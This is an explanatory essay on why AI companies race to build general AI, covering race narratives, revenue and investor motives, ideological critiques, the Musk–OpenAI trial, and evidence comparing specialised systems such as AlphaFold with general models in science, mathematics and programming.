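Even if Bessent is right about China, his argument doesn't explain why American companies have to race one another. OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle slow down together and stay ahead of any Chinese lab, if their lead was large enough. An American breakthrough could also speed up China's programme, if Musk was right about how China would respond. After reading about China's AI plans in July 2017, he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

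### Talk of a race

People may also help create a race by talking about one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety. More recently, Computer Weekly reported that a group of British experts writing for a Cambridge University project had warned that the image of an arms race can become self-fulfilling, and that this matters more than whether it is accurate (*Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

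The two-lab game suggests how this could happen. At the higher risk levels, a lab holds back only if it is at least 58% confident that its rival will too. Each executive or minister who announces that the other side will never stop makes that confidence harder to reach. Talk of villains has a similar effect because it makes losing seem worse. Fisher and Severini made much the same objection to calling AGI inevitable, though the harmful belief in that case is about the technology rather than about rivals.

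Musk's emails show how badly an insider can misjudge a rival. In February 2016 he thought the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind built no such thing in that time. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI no chance of being relevant. Overestimating competitors makes sense for one company, since preparing for a rival that turns out to be slow does little harm. But if every company does it, they all prepare for a faster race than the one they are in, and so speed it up.

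Still, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric of a race reflects real changes in strategy, such as competition for a small number of talented researchers. OpenAI's founders raised salaries because they believed DeepMind was about to make serious offers, which could have drawn researchers away whether or not anyone called it a race.

### Leading from the front

A company that stays at the frontier to influence safety also speeds up AI development. Amodei admits this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough to validate the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and thinks the Race to the Top is a powerful way to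 counteract it.

Anthropic has probably done some of both. For example, it committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The practice is spreading, but through a government rather than the pressure on rivals that Amodei describes. His evidence for that pressure comes mainly from his own experience of hiring, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

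Some of the company's researchers are not convinced. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Curi and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on the science of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

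OpenAI's position contains a similar tension. Pachocki says the company turned to scaling because it seemed the only way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI", and that it now works towards recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to stay there. But he also says that researchers should not necessarily choose, collectively, to greatly accelerate AI research. Each step makes sense for a company that has to stay at the frontier, but it also raises the pace that other companies have to match.

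A Race to the Top probably works best for practices that rivals can copy with little disadvantage to themselves, such as publishing a risk report or using a better safety technique. Slowing down is different, because a company that copies it may lose its place to one that doesn't. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he now asks for laws to limit the speed of AI development rather than relying on Anthropic's example alone.

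## Money, belief and curiosity as the real motives

A less flattering explanation for Amodei's request is that his company, one of the leading ones, wants the government to hold back its rivals. Critics also doubt the other reasons companies give for building AGI. Some think the companies mainly want money, and others think their founders have an almost religious belief in superintelligence. Some researchers admit that they work on it out of curiosity.

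### The market for labour

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn each year if it made every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output. According to *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, whereas a software company would normally count what customers spend on software. Alex Brunicki, an investor, told Nolan that the market for AI that does a job from start to finish is "essentially the labor market".

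An analyst quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) estimates that spending on business software outside China is almost $1.5 trillion a year. Anthropic reportedly estimates that workers' wages are worth 20 times as much, so a company that replaces workers competes for far more money than one that sells them tools. Anthropic has captured very little of that money so far. Half of the Fortune 500 companies pay it $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it.

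The $30 trillion figure is almost certainly too high as a forecast. Fred Hickey, a technology analyst, called it absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The figure also seems to value the work at roughly what people are paid to do it, but competition between AI companies would probably push the price far lower. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the number as a kind of mission statement and to look at nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported ambition of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That target is less than 1% of $30 trillion, so a company can doubt the estimate and still see an enormous amount of money to be made.

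The threshold of around $100 billion in OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft is weaker evidence that the goal is to replace labour. A system could earn that much by doing, for one year, one three-hundredth of the work in Anthropic's estimate. The threshold seems to measure when early investors have done well, which could happen long before a machine can replace most workers.

A company that wants a large share of $30 trillion of work has a good reason to try building a general system, because that work includes far more kinds of task than anyone could build separate models for. Still, money explains automation better than it explains generality, since narrow models that did every paid job would earn as much as one general system.

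### A story for investors

The AI Now Institute thinks the idea of AGI also helps companies raise money before they have much to sell. It draws on a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, who says companies such as OpenAI first used the term as shorthand for a machine that rivals human intelligence and later made it "central to their marketing efforts".

A distant goal can attract investors because the possible reward is so large. Suppose one company is certain to earn $1 billion a year, and another has a 1% chance of building a system that earns $1 trillion a year. The second company will probably fail, but its expected earnings are ten times as high. Investors who accept this reasoning only have to believe the chance is not much smaller than 1%.

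A vague goal makes that belief hard to disprove. Customers can see whether a promised translation program translates well, but a company that promises AGI can describe almost any result as a step towards it. The AI Now Institute complains that people excuse the faults of today's models on the grounds that AGI will be something wholly new. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit whoever is trying to build it, and that the vagueness helps executives avoid accountability for private and public money. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is an investor in the Stargate data-centre project, nevertheless said at its launch that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

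Such promises can raise money even if they turn out to be wrong. In the 1980s the US government spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the programme's supporters promised new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The institute says the programme failed even by its own standards.

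This account explains why companies keep talking about AGI better than why their founders chose to pursue it. According to AI Now's own history, most developers had dropped the idea before companies revived it in the 2010s, so it was probably not easy to sell when DeepMind's founders adopted it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, so its donors could not expect a financial return.

AI companies also have real customers now. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's filing to sell shares, reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Still, investors were paying mostly for earnings they expected in the future. Press reports said Anthropic wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even the lower figure was about 23 times its annual revenue at July's pace, close to the ratio of 21 for a group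 of 199 internet companies in October 1999, shortly before the dot-com crash. The difference is that Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast.

### Warnings as a business strategy

In the same filing, Anthropic wrote of an "age of miracles" and of "existential risks to society". Such warnings may help sell the product, because a machine that could end the world also sounds very powerful. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, calls this "criti-hype", in which critics repeat the industry's boasts but present them as bad news.

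Doctorow also thinks the warnings could help the companies escape competition. Customers can easily switch between chatbots, so when one company releases a better model, its rivals have to spend billions to catch up. The companies would be better off if they agreed to stop, but antitrust law forbids that. A truce would also leave the market open to Chinese models that customers can run themselves, which Doctorow says are only four months behind. If the companies could persuade the government that superintelligence is too dangerous for open competition, they might get permission for a truce and protection from Chinese competitors.

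AI companies do have a commercial incentive to warn about the dangers of AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the related complaint that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, such as his call for the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. But people were giving similar warnings long before there was a market to protect. In the 1960s, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. Altman and Musk were discussing the dangers in 2015, when OpenAI had no product. It seems more likely that the companies' leaders believed the warnings before they found them useful.

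Part of Doctorow's argument depends on AI companies losing money on every new customer. This is hard to believe of Anthropic, whose operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in six months, according to a filing published five weeks later. His complaint about unusual definitions of profit is better supported. Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, but this excludes some charitable donations and the cost of paying employees in shares. With those included, it made an operating loss of $693 million.

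### Belief in superintelligence

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that a group of related ideologies drives the pursuit of AGI. These include transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If the future could contain trillions of happy minds, even very slightly raising the chance of reaching it might matter more than anything people could do for those alive today. On this reasoning, someone who thinks AGI will decide whether that future happens has an overwhelming reason to work on it.

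Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the 20th-century eugenics movement, whose supporters also hoped to produce superior people. They also object to generality itself, because engineers normally test a system against a defined purpose and a system meant to do everything has none. Gebru and Torres think researchers should build systems with a clear and limited task.

Some of the people who shaped the field clearly held such beliefs. Goertzel, for example, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, a book about the spread of intelligence beyond humanity. Hanna and Bender mention reports that Sutskever led OpenAI staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

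James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argue that it treats movements with conflicting politics as a single plot, and that transhumanism has a long left-wing tradition. Their objection to the TESCREAL label is fair. An idea's connection to eugenics also doesn't show that the people who hold it today are eugenicists, or that it is false.

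A bigger problem for the account is that people with much the same beliefs disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whom Hanna and Bender also describe, thinks superintelligence could transform the future and wants to stop companies from building it. So the belief can explain why someone considers AGI the most important subject in the world, but not why they build it. They may do so because they trust their own team to make it safe, or because they want the money or the credit.

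### Curiosity and prestige

In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, why he was still working on it when he had said he expected governments to misuse it. According to *The New Yorker*, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

People may also build AGI for personal reasons. They may like the other people who work on it, want to be famous for it, or hope that seeing an artificial mind will help them understand their own. Some do it because they fear death or hope to bring back someone who has died. A motive can be common without having much effect on the outcome. For example, if most employees come for the salary but a few curious ones have the important ideas, curiosity may matter more than the number of people motivated by it suggests.

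Curiosity is the motive that best explains why companies try to build general intelligence rather than narrow models. If narrow models could already do every useful task, a person who wanted cures or profits would have what they wanted, but a person who wanted to know how general intelligence works would not. Curiosity explains why talented people want these jobs better than it explains where the money for salaries and data centres comes from.

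### Who gains from the gamble

A rational person who believes AGI could kill everyone might still want to build it quickly. *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (Mironov, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, AGI could arrive in 3 years with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or in 15 years with a 5% chance. If it doesn't kill everyone, it has a 20% chance of curing all illness and ageing.

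Consider two people, aged 30 and 75, who care only about their own lives. Suppose the younger one is sure to live another 3 years and has a 98% chance of living another 15, while the older one's chances are 90% and one in three. Their prospects are then:

| | AGI kills them | AGI cures them |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, AGI in 3 years | 20% | 16% |
| Aged 30, AGI in 15 years | 5% | 19% |
| Aged 75, AGI in 3 years | 18% | 14% |
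| Aged 75, AGI in 15 years | 2% | 6% |

The 30-year-old should wait, because waiting gives them a higher chance of being cured and a lower chance of being killed. Hurrying raises the 75-year-old's chance of being cured by 8 percentage points and their chance of being killed by 16 points. That is worthwhile if they value the cure more than about twice as much as the years they would lose, which is quite possible if the cure adds many decades to their life.

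This describes elderly politicians better than it does the people running AI companies. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, and Hassabis is 50. Mironov's argument about power fits them better. Suppose a button creates AGI, with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of great prosperity. A selfish person has reason to press it if what they could gain is worth more than a quarter of what they would lose by dying. An ordinary person would gain a share of the prosperity, but a chief executive whose company controls the AGI might also gain enormous power, perhaps permanently. Both face the same risk of death, so the executive has more reason to press the button.

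A billionaire already has an unusually pleasant life and may get little from more wealth, so this argument works only if they care a lot about power or their place in history. It also assumes that they care about nobody else, but a parent of young children might reject the gamble at any age.

### What projects and researchers say they want

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), a report from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build AGI. He sorted their stated goals into categories such as benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge and making a profit. The first two were the most common. Companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, and academic projects to advance knowledge. A repeat survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum in 2020 found 72 projects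 in 37 countries.

These surveys are evidence of stated justifications rather than motives, since a company that wanted only profit would still have good reason to say it wanted to benefit humanity. They also count each project once, so a tiny group gets the same weight as Google DeepMind, whose motives matter far more.

Researchers in the wider field have different priorities from the labs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed nearly 500 AI researchers for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the respondents, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In the same survey, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, a result the AI Now Institute highlights.

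So the pursuit of AGI doesn't simply reflect what AI researchers as a whole want. But most of the respondents were academics, and people who believe strongly in AGI may be more likely to join a frontier lab. The respondents also made their forecast about scaling before AI's rapid progress in 2026, and many might answer differently now.

### Motives on trial

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 produced better evidence about motives because it made private writing public. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman and Brockman had set out to enrich themselves, and as evidence they showed the jury a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman had told Musk days earlier that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*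 (2026) reported that Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial.

In another entry, quoted by Local News Matters, Brockman expected "a very nasty fight" over becoming a for-profit. He thought Musk would be correct to say that the others "weren't honest with him" about still wanting to make that change without him. According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, Brockman testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission.

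The journal is strong evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, since he had no audience to impress, but much weaker evidence that he was building AGI for that reason. He joined OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and a person can want to carry out a mission and also wonder how to make a billion dollars from it. Musk's lawyers also chose which entries to emphasise.

OpenAI's side accused Musk of similar motives. Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Altman said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). OpenAI also argued that Musk himself had once supported commercial structures (Tabios, *Jury rejects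 Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Because the verdict was about the deadline, it did not settle whether anyone had acted out of greed. The nine jurors were unanimous, and although their role was advisory, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

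### Sincere beliefs and commercial decisions

People can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely, as a well-paid doctor can believe in medicine. But a sincere belief may have little influence on what a company does. Karpf believes Amodei is genuinely worried about AI, but thinks the worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that the company also released a more powerful version of its Opus model in September 2026, while it was lobbying for a slowdown.

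Neither decision settles the question, because a company that thinks it must stay near the front to make AI safer needs money and new models just as much as one that only wants to get rich. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. That fits Karpf's view, but the worried lab in the two-lab game also races when it expects its rival to race. A better test would be a choice in which safety and profit clearly conflict and a rival would not take the company's place.

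The motives of Anthropic's founders may also matter less as the company's financial obligations grow. The seven founders hold special shares that give them firm control, so ordinary shareholders can't easily force them to put profit first. But Anthropic has promised to spend $637 billion on computing, according to an investor quoted by Fried. That is about nine and a half years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Many of the contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the computers, although either side can end its large deal with Musk's company SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Anthropic now has to sell an enormous amount of AI to meet these commitments.

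## Whether hard problems need a general system

AI companies could sell specialised systems instead of trying to build AGI. Several researchers think this would be wiser, because specialised systems could provide nearly everything people hope to get from AGI. If they are right, wanting to solve unsolved problems is a reason to build more systems like AlphaFold, and companies have to justify AGI on grounds of cost, inevitability or competition.

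### Proposals for doing without AGI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people value AI for its services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, so a collection of systems could provide every service, as long as someone can keep adding new services. Drexler therefore includes developing new services as one of the services, and AI would increasingly do this work itself. He calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services.

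In an AGI agent, the same system learns new skills and acts in the world. Drexler would separate these functions, so that some programs build AI systems and others perform tasks. Engineers could then test each part before using it and have independent systems check one another's proposals for mistakes.

Drexler writes that his proposed services could together do anything an AGI could, which makes the "C" in the proposal's name effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He objects to putting all these abilities into one agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals. He thinks scientific curiosity would encourage people to build such an agent, but that military and economic competition do not in themselves require one. He still expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it.

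Language models have complicated Drexler's proposal since 2019. One model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so adapting a general model is often the easiest way to create a new service. Drexler had allowed for broad knowledge in narrow jobs, since a translation program works better with some knowledge of the world. But his proposal now seems more useful as advice on how to organise general models than as a reason to avoid building them.

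*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that have all three and let companies build the rest, which he calls Tool AI. Tool AI includes a program that plays Go brilliantly, because it is narrow, and a very capable general system that only answers questions, because it has little autonomy. He thinks systems with two of the three properties still need careful management.

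Aguirre argues that physics and medicine already have plenty of brilliant people, who would make faster progress with better tools. Some of the best tools also take relatively little computation. He estimates that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, so a legal limit on computation could rule out superintelligence and still be far above what systems like AlphaFold need.

He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. This does not help patients who will die in the meantime, but an AGI that went badly wrong would not help them either.

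The boundary around Tool AI may be hard to maintain. Aguirre himself notes that greatly improving one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He also gives the example of self-driving cars. Driving seems narrow, and a fairly small system can do it well most of the time, but a car needs broad knowledge of the world to be safe in unusual situations.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue, more radically, that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult. They think Carlsen seems good at chess only because people in general are bad at it. Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have so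 little of these that they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

Both sides can be right, since a brain may be very limited relative to all imaginable tasks and still be far more general than AlphaFold. Companies want a machine that does the tasks people care about, not every possible task, and the limits of the human brain don't show that such a machine is impossible.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal is fairly close to AGI. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at other useful tasks, and they would measure progress by how quickly it learns. They expect it to consist of specialised parts, so the AI that predicts protein shapes would not also do the laundry. But a system that could quickly produce an expert for any job would meet many definitions of AGI, even if its experts were separate models.

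### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method can beat another on average over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program knows which of three mushrooms are poisonous and has to guess about a fourth. Of the 16 ways to label four mushrooms as poisonous or safe, only two fit what the program knows, one in which the fourth mushroom is poisonous and one in which it is safe. If these are equally likely, the program will be right half the time, whether it compares the mushrooms carefully, tosses a coin or always answers "safe".

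The same reasoning works for any number of mushrooms. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible problems with two answers.

In practice, people can do better than tossing a coin. If the fourth mushroom looks just like two poisonous ones, it is probably poisonous too. The theorem averages equally over every imaginable world, and in nearly all of them poison has nothing to do with species, colour or smell. No method can learn in those worlds, because the known cases contain no information about the others.

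Goldblum and colleagues measure the structure in data by how much a computer can compress it. The chance of shortening a random string of binary digits by *k* digits or more is at most 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 21 digits. Real data usually shrinks by far more than 21 digits, so it is very unlike the random data that dominates the theorem's average.

The researchers then tested whether one method could use the structure in very different kinds of data. They turned tables of flight delays and advertisement clicks into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned from the data, even though these tables have none of the spatial patterns found in photographs. GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones, and even language models with random parameters did so to some extent. The real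 world also tends to be simpler than it might have been, so one method can do well on many subjects.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a version of the theorem about search problems: all search methods perform equally well over a set of problems only if every problem is equally likely and shuffling the values in any problem gives another problem in the set. For a climber looking for the highest point on a map, this would mean that the height of each square metre was unrelated to the height of the next. On real hills, nearby points have similar heights, so walking uphill is a sensible way to find the top. Igel and Toussaint conclude that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

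In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020), who helped prove the theorems, agrees that they don't imply that all problems are equally likely. But he adds that pointing out that real problems have structure doesn't show which method suits them. A method does well when it fits the problems it is used on, and people have to argue for that fit or test it. So the theorems don't rule out a general system, but its defenders need more than the structure of the world to show that a language model is the right one.

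The theorem is also about learning methods, and the same method can train both general and specialised models. The better argument for specialisation is that unrelated tasks have to share a model's limited capacity, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

### Proteins and storms

All sides cite AlphaFold. People supplied most of what made the problem solvable, including thousands of known protein structures to learn from, databases of related proteins in other species, and a network design that took account of molecular geometry. In the 2020 round of the field's main competition, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, which made it about as accurate as many experiments, and no general system of the time could have competed with it.

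Later versions of AlphaFold have become broader but remain limited to biology. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs.

AlphaFold 3 was less reliable for structures unlike those in its training data, a serious weakness in a tool for inventing drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in one test. It also estimates how strongly a drug will bind to its target, and the company says it does this more accurately than the best physics-based methods and at a fraction of the cost. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that a specialised system can learn to handle unfamiliar cases within its field.

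Some biological models are now built using an approach from general AI. Biohub (2026) trained a language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, hoping it would learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. The approach resembles the one behind GPT-3, but uses protein sequences instead of English text. A companion model predicts the proteins' structures.

None of this has produced an approved drug. Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in November 2026 and said it was still moving its first drugs towards clinical trials. The company now combines its specialised models with AI agents that reason about complex biological systems. So the best-known specialist in the field also wants something more flexible, probably because choosing which protein to target is less clearly defined than predicting a protein's shape.

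Weather forecasting also has a clear target, and forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. Google developed the 2025 version of its cyclone model using a reconstruction of past global weather and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the latest model can give people an extra day of warning.

Independent results are also good. A team at the University at Albany tested the model on 385 cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). It beat the US government's hurricane models at every interval from one to five days ahead, and for forecasts more than a day ahead it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It also predicted rapid strengthening at least as reliably as existing tools, with fewer false alarms. Lowry reports in *The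 AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that the model was predicting the paths of Atlantic and Pacific storms better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October 2026. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

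The Albany team also found that the model tended to underestimate the peak strength of storms, was less consistent in some oceans than others, and gave too narrow a range of possible outcomes. Extreme storms are rare, so this may be another case of a specialised system performing poorly where it has few examples. But a language model would have no obvious advantage there, and would do better to run the weather model and explain the forecast.

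### The mathematics of 2026

General systems have had their most impressive successes in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

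In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the question for 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof. In November AI also helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

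Frontier models train on general text and on tasks that a program can check, and mathematics has an unusually large number of such tasks. People supplied the questions, the published mathematics that the models learned from, and the software that checks proofs.

In the case of Navier–Stokes, people may also have supplied a promising method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still had to complete an extremely difficult proof. In November he and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI and needed no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

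Specialised AI had already made progress on similar questions. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani, Buckmaster and colleagues trained neural networks to satisfy the equations of simpler fluid problems, and found very accurate numerical candidates for solutions that blow up. These candidates were useful, but they were not proofs, and people had to decide which equations to study and what kind of solution to look for.

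An unsolved problem has no known correct answers to learn from, so nobody could have trained a model on the unit distance conjecture the way DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins. A model has to learn from other problems and apply those ideas to the new one. This is good evidence that a mathematical system has to be general within mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it needs to know about law or cooking. A model that had read only mathematics, and enough English to follow it, might have done just as well.

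The results also go far beyond three famous problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the annualized rate was about 16 times the previous record.

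Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the explanation that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which would make it more like a specialised search program.

The way OpenAI organised its agents on Navier–Stokes also fits part of Drexler's proposal. Thousands of agents worked on one bounded task, and separate software checked the result. The agents themselves fit the proposal less well, because they were copies of general models.

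### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

Direct comparisons are rarer, because specialised and general systems usually do different things. An early one comes from finance. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a collection of text that was about half financial. GPT-4 had no special training in finance. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*

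| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of sentences in financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Judging the tone of financial posts and headlines | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about the price of gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial contracts | 61 | 57 |
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |

The scores are out of 100. GPT-4 scored higher on four of the five tasks, with the widest margins in judging news sentences and answering questions about reports. But OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on training, so the comparison doesn't show that a general model beats a specialised one of the same size.

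The same paper includes scores for small models that other researchers had trained on labelled examples of a single task. One scored 95 on the gold headlines and another scored 83 at finding names, both well above GPT-4. Specialising in a single task apparently made up for using a much weaker model, which specialising in finance had not done. Current general models would probably do better than GPT-4 did.

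Programming contests provide a comparison within one company. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company prepared a model, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Researchers gave o1, a general reasoning model, extra training in programming and designed a contest strategy by hand. The system divided each problem into parts, generated thousands of programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and chose which to submit. OpenAI estimated that this strategy added nearly 60 points compared with submitting programs at random.

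OpenAI then tested o3, a later and more general model, without any of these hand-built methods.

| Model | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Score at the 2024 olympiad, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | Not tested |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-built strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

The olympiad scores are for 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants. A gold medal required about 360 points, which o1-ioi reached only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. The newer model had also learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one, a technique nobody had programmed into it.

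We would expect this result from Sutton's argument about computing power, since a method that learned from more experience beat one that relied on human ideas about the task. But o3 had also trained on many programming problems, so the result is stronger evidence against designing strategies by hand than against training a model for one field.

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof, a specialised system that wrote proofs in a formal language, and another system for geometry. A language model had translated about a million problems into the formal language, and AlphaProof had trained on problems derived from them. For the contest, people translated the problems by hand. The two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for one problem, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half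 hours.

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and answered within the time limit. DeepMind's model still had some specialised preparation, because the company had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores that year.

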